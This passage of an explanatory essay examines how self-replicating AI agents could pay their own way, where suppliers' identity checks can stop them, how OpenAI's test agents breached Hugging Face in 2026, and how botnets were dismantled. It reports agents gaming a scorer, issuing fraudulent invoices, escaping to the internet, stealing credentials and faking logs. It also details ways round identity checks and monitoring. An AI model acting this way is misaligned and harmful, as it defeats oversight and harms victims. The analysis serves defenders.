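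A few agents have made money in unusual ways. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and, according to its builder, earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, barely enough to pay for the cheap hosted model. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* describes iLands, a platform with about 80,000 agents that go dormant when they run out of credit. One of them, Pip, emailed a philosopher at Cambridge to ask for small paid jobs. After he posted the email online, strangers offered Pip $20 for a task and $50 to describe what it was like to be an AI agent. The $50 offer was presumably for the novelty, which would wear off if thousands of agents offered the same.

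The largest sums have come from speculation. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. They consider this kind of income fragile because it usually depends on launching a joke currency. But a single such success could keep an AI running for years while it fails the break-even test, since a million dollars would rent the illustrative server for nearly six years.

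An agent could also turn to crime. In the test with seven models, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, although nobody had told it to cheat. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices, so we don't know how many people would have paid. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its methods to whatever pays best may drift into fraud.

### The design of a self-sovereign agent

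Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without human supervision, which they call operational independence. It has resource autonomy, so it obtains and spends enough money to keep running without a sponsor. It is persistent, because it can move or copy itself so that no single company can easily shut it down. It can also adapt its methods when conditions change.

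The proposed agent has three mechanisms to produce these properties. It earns money and pays its own bills from a wallet. It uses any surplus to rent more servers and start copies of itself there. It also monitors its results, tests changes to its own code and reverses those that make the results worse.

Many of the things an AI would need to keep itself running are for sale. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet, and whoever has its secret key controls the money. Some cloud companies accept cryptocurrency, as does OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Payment systems such as x402 let a program pay for each request at the time it is made. Copying an agent's files to a rented server is routine, as the BobClaw example showed.

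A reliable income is the main missing part. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that agents still accumulate errors over long tasks and often damage their existing abilities when they modify themselves. They argue that an agent needn't be profitable all the time or at every kind of work, since one narrow trade could be enough. That seems right, but a narrow trade is easier for a platform to notice and ban.

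Their paper describes four levels of progress, and an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs is only at the second. It still depends on one server or one account that requires identification, so a company can stop it however much money it has. It reaches the third level when its copies meet the growth condition. They argue that controls by cloud companies and governments would therefore make such agents rarer but could not rule them out.

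People are already trying to build AI agents that pay their own running costs. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, an experiment from February 2026 in which an agent must pay for its own servers and computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. If the agent makes a profit, it can use the money to fund a copy of itself. The article gives no figure for the agent's earnings.

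### A population of servers that pay their own rent

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a simpler system with no language model. Each of their servers shares freely licensed videos and has a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a copy of itself, or do nothing. If it has less than two days left and can't pay, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it knows of.

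A new server inherits the program, a list of about three million videos, and the address of the human operator's emergency wallet. Its parent pays for a 30-day lease and gives it 40 per cent of the remaining Bitcoin. The only inherited trait that varies is "caution", which determines how much money a server must keep after making a copy. The default is enough for 90 days. A server with funds for R days has funds for about 0.6R − 6 days after copying itself, so at the default setting it waits until it has enough for 160 days.

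The researchers ran the real program on a private copy of the Bitcoin network, with an imitation of SporeStack, a company that rents out servers for cryptocurrency. Rent was €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day. In the first run, the original server had €10,000 and no income. It and its descendants grew to 33 servers within 25 days and then stopped copying. The last one expired on day 153. The €10,000 paid for about 3,060 days of server time in total, however many servers shared it.

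In the second run, the servers received an income, and usually 40 to 80 of them were running at a time over the 510 days. Most servers didn't last, and 190 expired during the run, but a few rich ones kept replacing them. The less cautious servers made copies about 50 per cent faster while money was coming in. The cautious ones were no more likely to survive when the income stopped, perhaps because the pauses were short.

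The second result doesn't show that such a population could support itself. The researchers set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half the payments. They also stopped the income whenever the population reached 60 and restored it at 40, because their computer couldn't handle more, so the population stayed steady largely because they controlled it. No simulation of this kind can show whether real customers would pay or how real suppliers would respond. The storage cost about ten times as much as ordinary cloud storage, so only people who wanted material that other services refuse to carry would have a reason to buy it.

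The first run is more useful to someone trying to stop an AI, because it shows how slowly a lack of income takes effect. A population with €10,000 in reserve lasted five months without earning anything. SporeStack, the only supplier, could have ended it much sooner by cancelling the leases. Anyone who controlled the public code store could have done the same, because every server fetched updates from it once a minute without checking who had written them. A large AI model would run out of money faster, because $10,000 would rent the illustrative server for only three weeks.

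### Where suppliers can refuse

Identity checks have been one of the main obstacles to replication, but the businesses an AI would need to buy from differ a lot in how strict their checks are and in what checks the law requires.

Banks have the strictest duties to identify their customers, under anti-money-laundering laws in the United States and the European Union. Payment processors such as Stripe ask businesses for the owner's identity and a bank account, partly because of these laws and partly because their own banks require it. An AI needs a person to provide these for it. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an experiment in which an AI tries to earn $10,000 in 60 days, a human opened the accounts and then stepped back. Companies check identity mainly when an account is opened, so the helper's work may take only an hour. But investigators can trace the helper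 by name, and the helper can close the account later.

People can use cryptocurrency without a bank. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that people can open wallets and move funds without registering or identifying themselves. Exchanges, the companies that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, face stricter rules. In 2013, FinCEN, the US agency that enforces money-laundering rules, classified them as money transmitters, which have to check their customers, but it did not put people who merely use cryptocurrency in that category. The EU also requires exchanges to identify customers, and a law it adopted in 2024 bans them from keeping anonymous accounts from July 2027.

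These rules matter only when money passes through an exchange. An agent that receives Bitcoin and spends it directly on a server doesn't need one. If it needs ordinary money, a helper with a verified account can exchange the Bitcoin for it. Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level. This is true of Bitcoin, but many payments between programs use stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the tokens at any address. Bitcoin's transaction record is also public, so investigators who identify one of an AI's wallets can trace its payments to the AI's suppliers.

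Cloud companies usually ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and leave most of the identity check to the bank that issued the card. Their legal duty to check identity is much weaker than a bank's. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. The rule would not have covered an AI posing as an American. A stolen account also gets past the check, because the real customer has already passed it. Some sellers hardly check identity, and SporeStack advertises that it doesn't require an email address. Renting accelerators this way is harder because there are fewer sellers and the machines are expensive, but the example from the 2024 debate shows that it can be done.

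Work platforms such as Upwork check freelancers' identity documents under their own rules. Since 2023, EU tax law has also required platforms to collect the names and tax details of people who sell services through them. But human helpers can defeat such checks. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. An AI could use the same arrangement and do the work itself.

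Companies that rent out AI models have mostly decided for themselves how thoroughly to check customers' identities. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before they could use certain models. That year, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act required providers to identify ordinary customers. An agent could use a stolen API key or buy access through a reseller that accepts cryptocurrency.

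An agent that supports itself entirely by legal trade needs several of these businesses at once, but one helper with a genuine passport can pass all their checks. An agent with such a helper would do about as well against four checks as against one. Four checks would help defenders much more if they were independent, since if each stopped 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through them all.

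An AI may have trouble recruiting human helpers. On RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical tasks, a WIRED reporter offered himself for $5 an hour. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he made no money in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. But criminals have long found people willing to lend their bank accounts for a fee, and an AI could make the same offer.

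### What stricter checks would cost everyone else

Any check strict enough to stop most rogue agents would also stop some honest people. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers and a rogue AI controls ten of the accounts. A check that wrongly rejects one honest customer in a thousand would shut out about 1,000 people to catch at most ten accounts. The company could let people appeal, but it would need staff to review the appeals, and the AI could appeal too.

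Identity checks would reject some groups more than others. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many others have documents that foreign companies don't recognise. Dissidents and journalists may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. Every company that copies its customers' passports also creates a collection worth stealing, and a stolen collection would give later rogue agents identities to use.

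Qu and colleagues suggest other measures, such as watching for unusual patterns of server rental, adding costs to fully automated transactions, and using puzzles to distinguish people from programs. The last two conflict with what many businesses now want, because companies such as Google are building payment systems that let agents shop on customers' behalf. A rule that blocked every automated buyer would block those agents too. Requiring each agent to act for an identified person or company would be more practical, although this would again depend on checking identities.

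The burden of identity checks depends greatly on which services they apply to. Few individuals rent a server with eight accelerators at $20 or more an hour, and most businesses that do already have contracts and bank accounts in their own names. Strict checks on these customers would inconvenience few people and would make it harder for a self-hosted copy of a large model to pay for its own servers. They would not affect an agent that pays a dollar an hour to use a model and $5 a month for a server. To hinder that agent, governments would have to impose the same checks on services that hundreds of millions of ordinary people use.

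## How is an AI stopped while it runs on a company's servers?

When an agent's model is running on a company's machines, the company can stop it by ending its processes. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this takes much less time than noticing the problem and deciding which processes to end.

### The steps of a shutdown

A developer that wants to stop one of its own agents has six things to do, roughly in this order:

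1. **Notice.** A monitoring program or an outside victim reports something unusual, such as a program logging in to a system it has never used before.
2. **Attribute.** Staff trace the activity to particular agents and find out which model, task and machines they are using.
3. **Stop the processes.** Ending an agent's loop program stops that agent. Taking the model offline stops every agent that depends on it.
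4. **Revoke credentials and network access.** A password that one agent found still works for any other agent that has it, so staff cancel it and close the connections the agents used.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy logs and disks before they rebuild anything.
6. **Find what the agents left elsewhere.** This includes programs, accounts and stolen data on machines that belong to other people.

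Staff can't always follow this order. For instance, they may have to cut off a whole network before they know which agent is responsible. But an agent that loses a password while still running can look for another, and wiping a machine too early may destroy the only record of where the agent went next.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attackers were agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

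OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal software server. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI left the agents running.

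On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. However, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

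The clean-up removed the agents' access but did not change what the model had learned. The agents that built a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. If training rewards a model for getting around barriers, rebuilding one server is unlikely to stop it from trying again.

### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer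 would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got them.

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, also includes the agents' preparations on other companies' machines, so it runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The timeline lists about 17,600 actions, 44 per cent of them on 11 July.

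The attack shrank before anyone is known to have deliberately stopped an agent. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' network access on 13 July. Several of its security systems had raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze, nobody had put the alerts together at the time.

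Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had not identified the model behind the attack. But the agents were still running, and over the next six days they went back to attacking OpenAI's own network.

### From the alert to the last copy

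At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the software server. Nobody had yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The agents gained more access during those hours. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, which an agent that wanted to stay hidden might have used to interfere with the alerts. Two hours later, the agents created a new administrator account.

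| What OpenAI did | Date in July (UTC) | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Began stopping the active runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Deleted the administrator account created that day | 20 July, 00:55 | About 13 hours |
| Linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | About a day |
| Blocked the test from running anywhere | 20 July | About a day |
| Announced its responsibility | 21 July | 2 days |
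| Reported the model family shut down and its weights locked | 23 July | 4 days |
| Stopped training and inference for derivative models | 25 July | 6 days |
| Shut down one more version of the model | 29 July | 10 days |

In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages. They initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research programs involved, including those that had done nothing wrong.

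OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

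On 29 July, OpenAI shut down a little-used checkpoint of the model, a copy of the weights saved during training. Six days earlier, it had reported that the whole model family was shut down. So even a company searching its own machines, with full authority over them, missed a copy at first.

This part of the story comes from OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine the company's response and looked only at events up to 13 July.

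### What agents leave behind

Ending the processes doesn't undo what the agents have already done. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's storage. They used these to regain administrator access to the server. The key and code would have worked just as well if all the earlier agents' runs had ended by then.

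Other leftovers were on outsiders' machines. In later updates to its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. According to noze, they had also set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped its agents first, those programs could have kept running without instructions from any agent until Hugging Face removed them.

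In a case at Anthropic, a software package that came from one of its models ran on 15 outside systems. Shutting down the model has no effect on such a package. The website that hosts the package can withdraw it to prevent new installations, but somebody still has to remove it from each machine that already has it. The developer can warn only the machine owners it can identify.

An agent that causes no visible damage may finish its work long before anyone looks. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and the company learned of it only in August. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruder within days and announced the attack, so OpenAI could compare the announcement with its own findings. After weeks or months, there may be no process left to stop, and the remaining task is to find out what the agent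 saw or changed.

That depends on records, which agents can falsify. Wijk and colleagues studied agents' transcripts and found that about 7 per cent of the agents had successfully faked entries in them. All the fakes they found were small tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic.

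The amount of material also makes investigation difficult. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits on having AI agents read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but said they couldn't rule it out.

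### When the agent is somebody else's customer

Stopping an agent on a hosted model service is harder to organise because the provider runs the model but has no record of what the agent is for. A victim may not know which provider to call. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whether the attackers were using a hosted model or an open-weight one on their own machines.

If the victim reaches the right provider, the provider has to find the agent's account among perhaps millions. The best lead would be a distinctive detail in the victim's logs, such as the exact text of a command and the time it arrived, to the second. The provider could search its stored requests for that text, then look for other accounts with the same instructions or payment details. Hugging Face's logs would have supplied thousands of these leads. The search fails if the provider hasn't stored the requests, and some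 providers agree not to store them for certain business customers.

Without a lead from a victim, the provider has to judge accounts by what they ask the model to do. This can be unreliable, because a defender studying an attack sends much the same text as the attacker. When Hugging Face staff sent the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, and Hugging Face had to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. If the providers had automatically closed every account that sent such text, they would have closed the victim's account during the emergency.

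Once the provider has found the account, it can cancel the key within seconds. If the agent stole the key, the rightful customer also loses service until they get a new one. The agent's files remain on its rented server, and someone could start it again with a key from another provider. The hosting company can copy the server's disk before the provider acts, since the disk may contain the agent's instructions, its other keys and the addresses of further copies. The two companies could then cut off all the copies at the same time, before any of them could switch providers. But copying the disk while the agent is running gives it more time to do damage, so this is sensible only if the hosting company can work quickly or isolate the server first.

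Businesses that run their own agents can buy tools for the simpler cases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and can block the credentials an agent needs. It presumably works only on agents that the business has connected to it, and a rogue agent's operator would have no reason to connect theirs.

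### Faster procedures

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. A separate AI system reads the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, and looks for signs of dangerous behaviour.

The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue because they saw no need to stop them. That would no longer be enough reason to let them continue if the system had classed the alert as severe.

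Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause. If OpenAI had met them on 19 July, it would have stopped the agents well before they read the 956 secrets, which happened 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. But an hour can still be too long. On 11 July, the agents first stole internal data from Hugging Face, and only 26 minutes later working credentials appeared on their message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them.

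OpenAI is therefore working on systems that end a test if the people paged don't respond, and it eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" in severe cases. It is also building tools to find and halt every run of a given test or agent across the company. The harm from a false alarm would depend greatly on what was stopped. A test can usually start again, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a customer's database may leave the database in a worse state than before.

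OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI used hindsight from the attack to improve the monitors for its later review, and if the current monitoring shares those improvements, it would be expected to do well on the same attack. A warning a little over a day before the breach would also have come too late for one outside victim. On 9 July, agents had already taken over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company.

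Anthropic has put more effort into measuring how often its monitoring misses attacks. Axios reports that, for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, 12 on some tries and 20 never, so the chance of catching a randomly chosen attack on a single try was between 23 and 47 per cent. A 30-minute rule doesn't help against an attack that never triggers an alert. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and real misbehaviour may be clumsier. METR researchers who spent three weeks attacking the system also found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, some of which now have fixes.

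### Was it ordinary negligence?

Some security experts blame these incidents more on the companies than on AI. Vishal Misra, the Columbia computer scientist, told Gulf News that no security engineer would ever have let that system run. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, so he has no obvious reason to be unfair to the company.

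The details largely support them. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, dismissed an alert two weeks before the attack about the agents that later carried it out, and restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the company's report. Hugging Face also made mistakes. According to noze, a misconfigured account gave the agents control of several groups of machines at once. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the familiar remedies still apply.

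If negligence caused the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, the law might give companies a reason to be more careful. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the laboratory.

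Negligence made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but it doesn't explain why so many agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, but others took part even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Stronger security would have protected Hugging Face from these agents without making them any more willing to stay within their task. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that stronger security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

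The attack is weak evidence about how an AI trying to survive would behave. OpenAI's report mentions no attempt by the agents to take their own weights, and it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. The agents had no apparent plan to keep running after a shutdown. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so future agents may be harder to stop.

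We can learn more from this case about the people who would have to stop an AI. OpenAI owned the machines, employed the experts and could shut down anything, yet it took ten days after the alert to find the last version of the model. If the model had escaped as a self-hosted copy on someone else's machines, OpenAI would have had no process to end on 19 July, and the owners of those machines might have had nobody on call.

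## How have networks of hijacked computers been shut down?

Police and security companies have spent about two decades shutting down botnets. Botnets are the closest precedent for self-hosted copies of an AI, because both can run on thousands of machines without the owners' knowledge. A botnet's operator has to send orders to the hijacked machines, and defenders have usually tried to block those orders because cleaning the machines one by one takes far longer.

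### How a botnet gets its orders

In the simplest design, a program called a bot runs on each hijacked machine and contacts a command server at an address in its code, usually a domain name. Police with a warrant can seize the server, or make the company that registered the domain name transfer the name to them. If they then point the name at their own computer, the bots report to that computer instead. This technique, called sinkholing, cuts off the operator's orders and gives investigators the addresses of infected machines. An internet carrier can also discard all traffic addressed to a command server, which is called null-routing.

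When a command server is blocked, the botnet's operator can set up another. The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) reports that the carrier Lumen blocked more than 550 servers of two related botnets, Kimwolf and Aisuru, in about four months from October 2025. According to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*, the operators recovered within a few hours each time. Kimwolf grew from about 800,000 machines to more than two million during the campaign.

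Some bots use a domain generation algorithm to determine where to look for orders. The algorithm turns the date into a list of domain names, so on any given day every bot computes the same list. Defenders have to block every name because the operator can register any one of them to send orders. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, eventually generated 50,000 names a day under about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ru). Each machine tried 500 of them, so one registered name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines on a given day. If defenders missed 50 names and the operator registered them all, about 40 per cent of the machines would find at least one.

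In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another. Each machine keeps a peer list with the addresses of some of the others. According to Sophos, a peer list in the Kelihos botnet could hold up to 250 addresses, and the machines formed almost a single cluster. Such a network has no central server to seize, but investigators can find many more machines from the peer list of each one they examine.

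### Turning a peer-to-peer network against itself

Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet first seen in 2003, lasted until 31 August 2026. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted it. Every 40 minutes, each Sality machine checked whether the machines on its peer list were still online. Machines that answered gained reputation, and those that repeatedly failed to answer dropped off the list. The bots accepted any publicly reachable machine that followed the protocol, so the defenders could join the network.

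The defenders began with the "super peers", the publicly reachable machines that relayed orders to the rest. They manipulated the bots' routine checks to make the bots discard the genuine super peers from their lists, then filled the empty places with sinkholes. Most infected machines were behind firewalls, where the defenders couldn't contact them, so they waited for those machines to contact a sinkhole during a routine check and then emptied their lists too.

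The operator couldn't repair the weakness because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and an improved version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. But the defenders couldn't command the bots to delete themselves, presumably because Sality accepted new programs only with the operator's digital signature.

Computers infected with Sality still need cleaning, even though its operator can no longer send it commands. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on them remains active. Infected files can presumably also still spread Sality to other computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and notify the infected computers' owners.

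### Seven takedowns and what came back

The table covers botnets that defenders attacked in different ways. The time to action runs from when researchers first saw the botnet to the main operation against it.

| Botnet | Machines | Time to action | Countries and legal powers | What survived or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million at its peak; some estimates reach 15 million | 3 months (2008–2009) | Registries for about 110 top-level domains, mostly by agreement | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
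| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | Almost 3 years (2011–2014) | More than ten countries; US civil and criminal court orders | A new version within six weeks |
| TrickBot | Over a million since 2016 | 4 years (2016–2020) | US court order for Microsoft; help from hosting companies abroad | New servers within days; active until early 2022 |
| Emotet | 1.6 million in under ten months | Over 6 years (2014–2021) | Eight countries; police took over the servers | Returned after ten months |
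| Kimwolf, Aisuru and two others | Over 3 million together | 5 months for Kimwolf, over a year for Aisuru (2024–2026) | US, Canada and Germany; US seizure warrants | A rebuilt Kimwolf, and imitators |
| Sality | About 15,000 at the end; up to 1 million at its peak | 23 years (2003–2026) | US, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania; domain seizures | Infected machines that the operator can't reach |
| X.CPE | Over 1.3 million television boxes | At least 4 months (2026) | Six companies and Japan's police | Malware built into the boxes |

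The number that matters for a shutdown is how many hijacked devices are running at the same time, but published counts can measure other things. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, writes that Sality infected more than 11 million devices. *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) instead gives that figure as the number of internet addresses linked to the botnet, and one home computer can have many addresses over the years. Another botnet, SocksEscort, infected 369,000 devices in 16 years but had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026, according to *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

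**Conficker** spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month before the worm appeared. In February 2009, Microsoft and other organisations formed a working group to register or block the domain names that the worm would generate. At first, each version generated 250 names a day. When the operators raised the number to 50,000, the group persuaded registries around the world to block names under the domain endings they managed. But the operators had also added peer-to-peer links, and in April they used them to distribute an update that installed other malware. They later abandoned the botnet, but many owners never cleaned their machines.

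The operation against **GameOver Zeus**, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had to cut off several channels at once. Its bots normally communicated through peer-to-peer links and fell back on domain names generated by an algorithm if those failed. CrowdStrike says defenders worked out the algorithm and sinkholed the names, and spread a false peer list that stopped the operator from adding new peers. They also disrupted his own servers, because he might otherwise have regained control in the first few hours. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but have not been able to arrest him. A new version appeared in July 2014 that had no peer-to-peer links and relied on generated names.

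**TrickBot** shows how quickly an operator can replace servers. In autumn 2020, the US military's Cyber Command reportedly sent the bots a false configuration that listed each bot's own address as its command server, but the operators recovered. Microsoft then persuaded a court in Virginia to let it disable the command servers, arguing partly that TrickBot infringed its copyright. Within about a week, Microsoft had disabled 120 of 128 servers, which included 69 it had identified at the start and 59 the operators had tried to add. But the operators kept rebuilding, and TrickBot was soon infecting new machines again.

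### Removing the program from a distance

In January 2021, police took over the servers of **Emotet**, malware that spread through email attachments and let other criminals' malware onto the machines it infected. They used its update system to replace the program on infected computers with a version that contacted the police and deleted itself on 25 April. The three-month delay gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police program didn't remove.

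Emotet returned that November, when machines infected with TrickBot began installing a new version of it. Criminals still had a large network from which to rebuild Emotet because earlier efforts had not completely shut down TrickBot.

The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the traffic of about 700,000 infected computers through its own servers and sent them a program that uninstalled Qakbot. Since 2016, an American judge has been able to authorise such changes to hijacked computers in many parts of the country with a single warrant. However, the warrant has no legal force abroad, and police from six other countries took part in the operation. Microsoft saw new Qakbot emails that December.

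Removing a program doesn't close the security hole that let it in. In January 2024, the FBI deleted malicious files from American routers infected with a botnet program called Moobot, and changed the routers' firewall settings to keep the attackers out. Resetting a router without choosing a new password would undo this protection. Lake (2026) reports in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* that a server found since then held records of active attacks and Moobot's source code, which anyone who obtains it can use to start another botnet.

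### The botnets of 2026

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, including Kimwolf and Aisuru. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), investigators seized domains and virtual servers in the United States, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the alleged operators. The department thanked more than 20 companies and other organisations, including Amazon, Google and PayPal, for their help.

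By then, some operators had begun to move their directories out of the authorities' reach. TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices* reports that unknown parties took down Kimwolf's command domains at least three times in December 2025. The botnet then began using the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain, a public record with copies stored on many computers. No registrar can hand over a name in that directory.

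CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a newer version of the botnet, already active in February, that tries five public services to find its server's address. If all five fail, it uses Tor, a network that hides a server's location. It isn't clear whether the original operators made this version. Canadian police arrested an alleged operator of the botnet in May, but an arrest can't stop other people from using the same methods.

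When a botnet posts its server's new address on a blockchain, defenders can read it as soon as the bots can and ask carriers to block it. They can't do this if the server is on Tor, which hides its address. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* reports the takedown of a botnet even though it had four separate command channels, including the Solana blockchain and the BitTorrent file-sharing network.

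Defenders can also reduce the number of new infections. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat because the security firm Synthient published the flaw that let it reach devices inside home networks. Other botnets then copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices. A similar shift happened in September 2025, after American authorities had dismantled a botnet called RapperBot. Clubic reports that another botnet, Aisuru, grew within days from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 daily active machines. If the same happened with AI, removing one population of copies without fixing the machines could make room for another.

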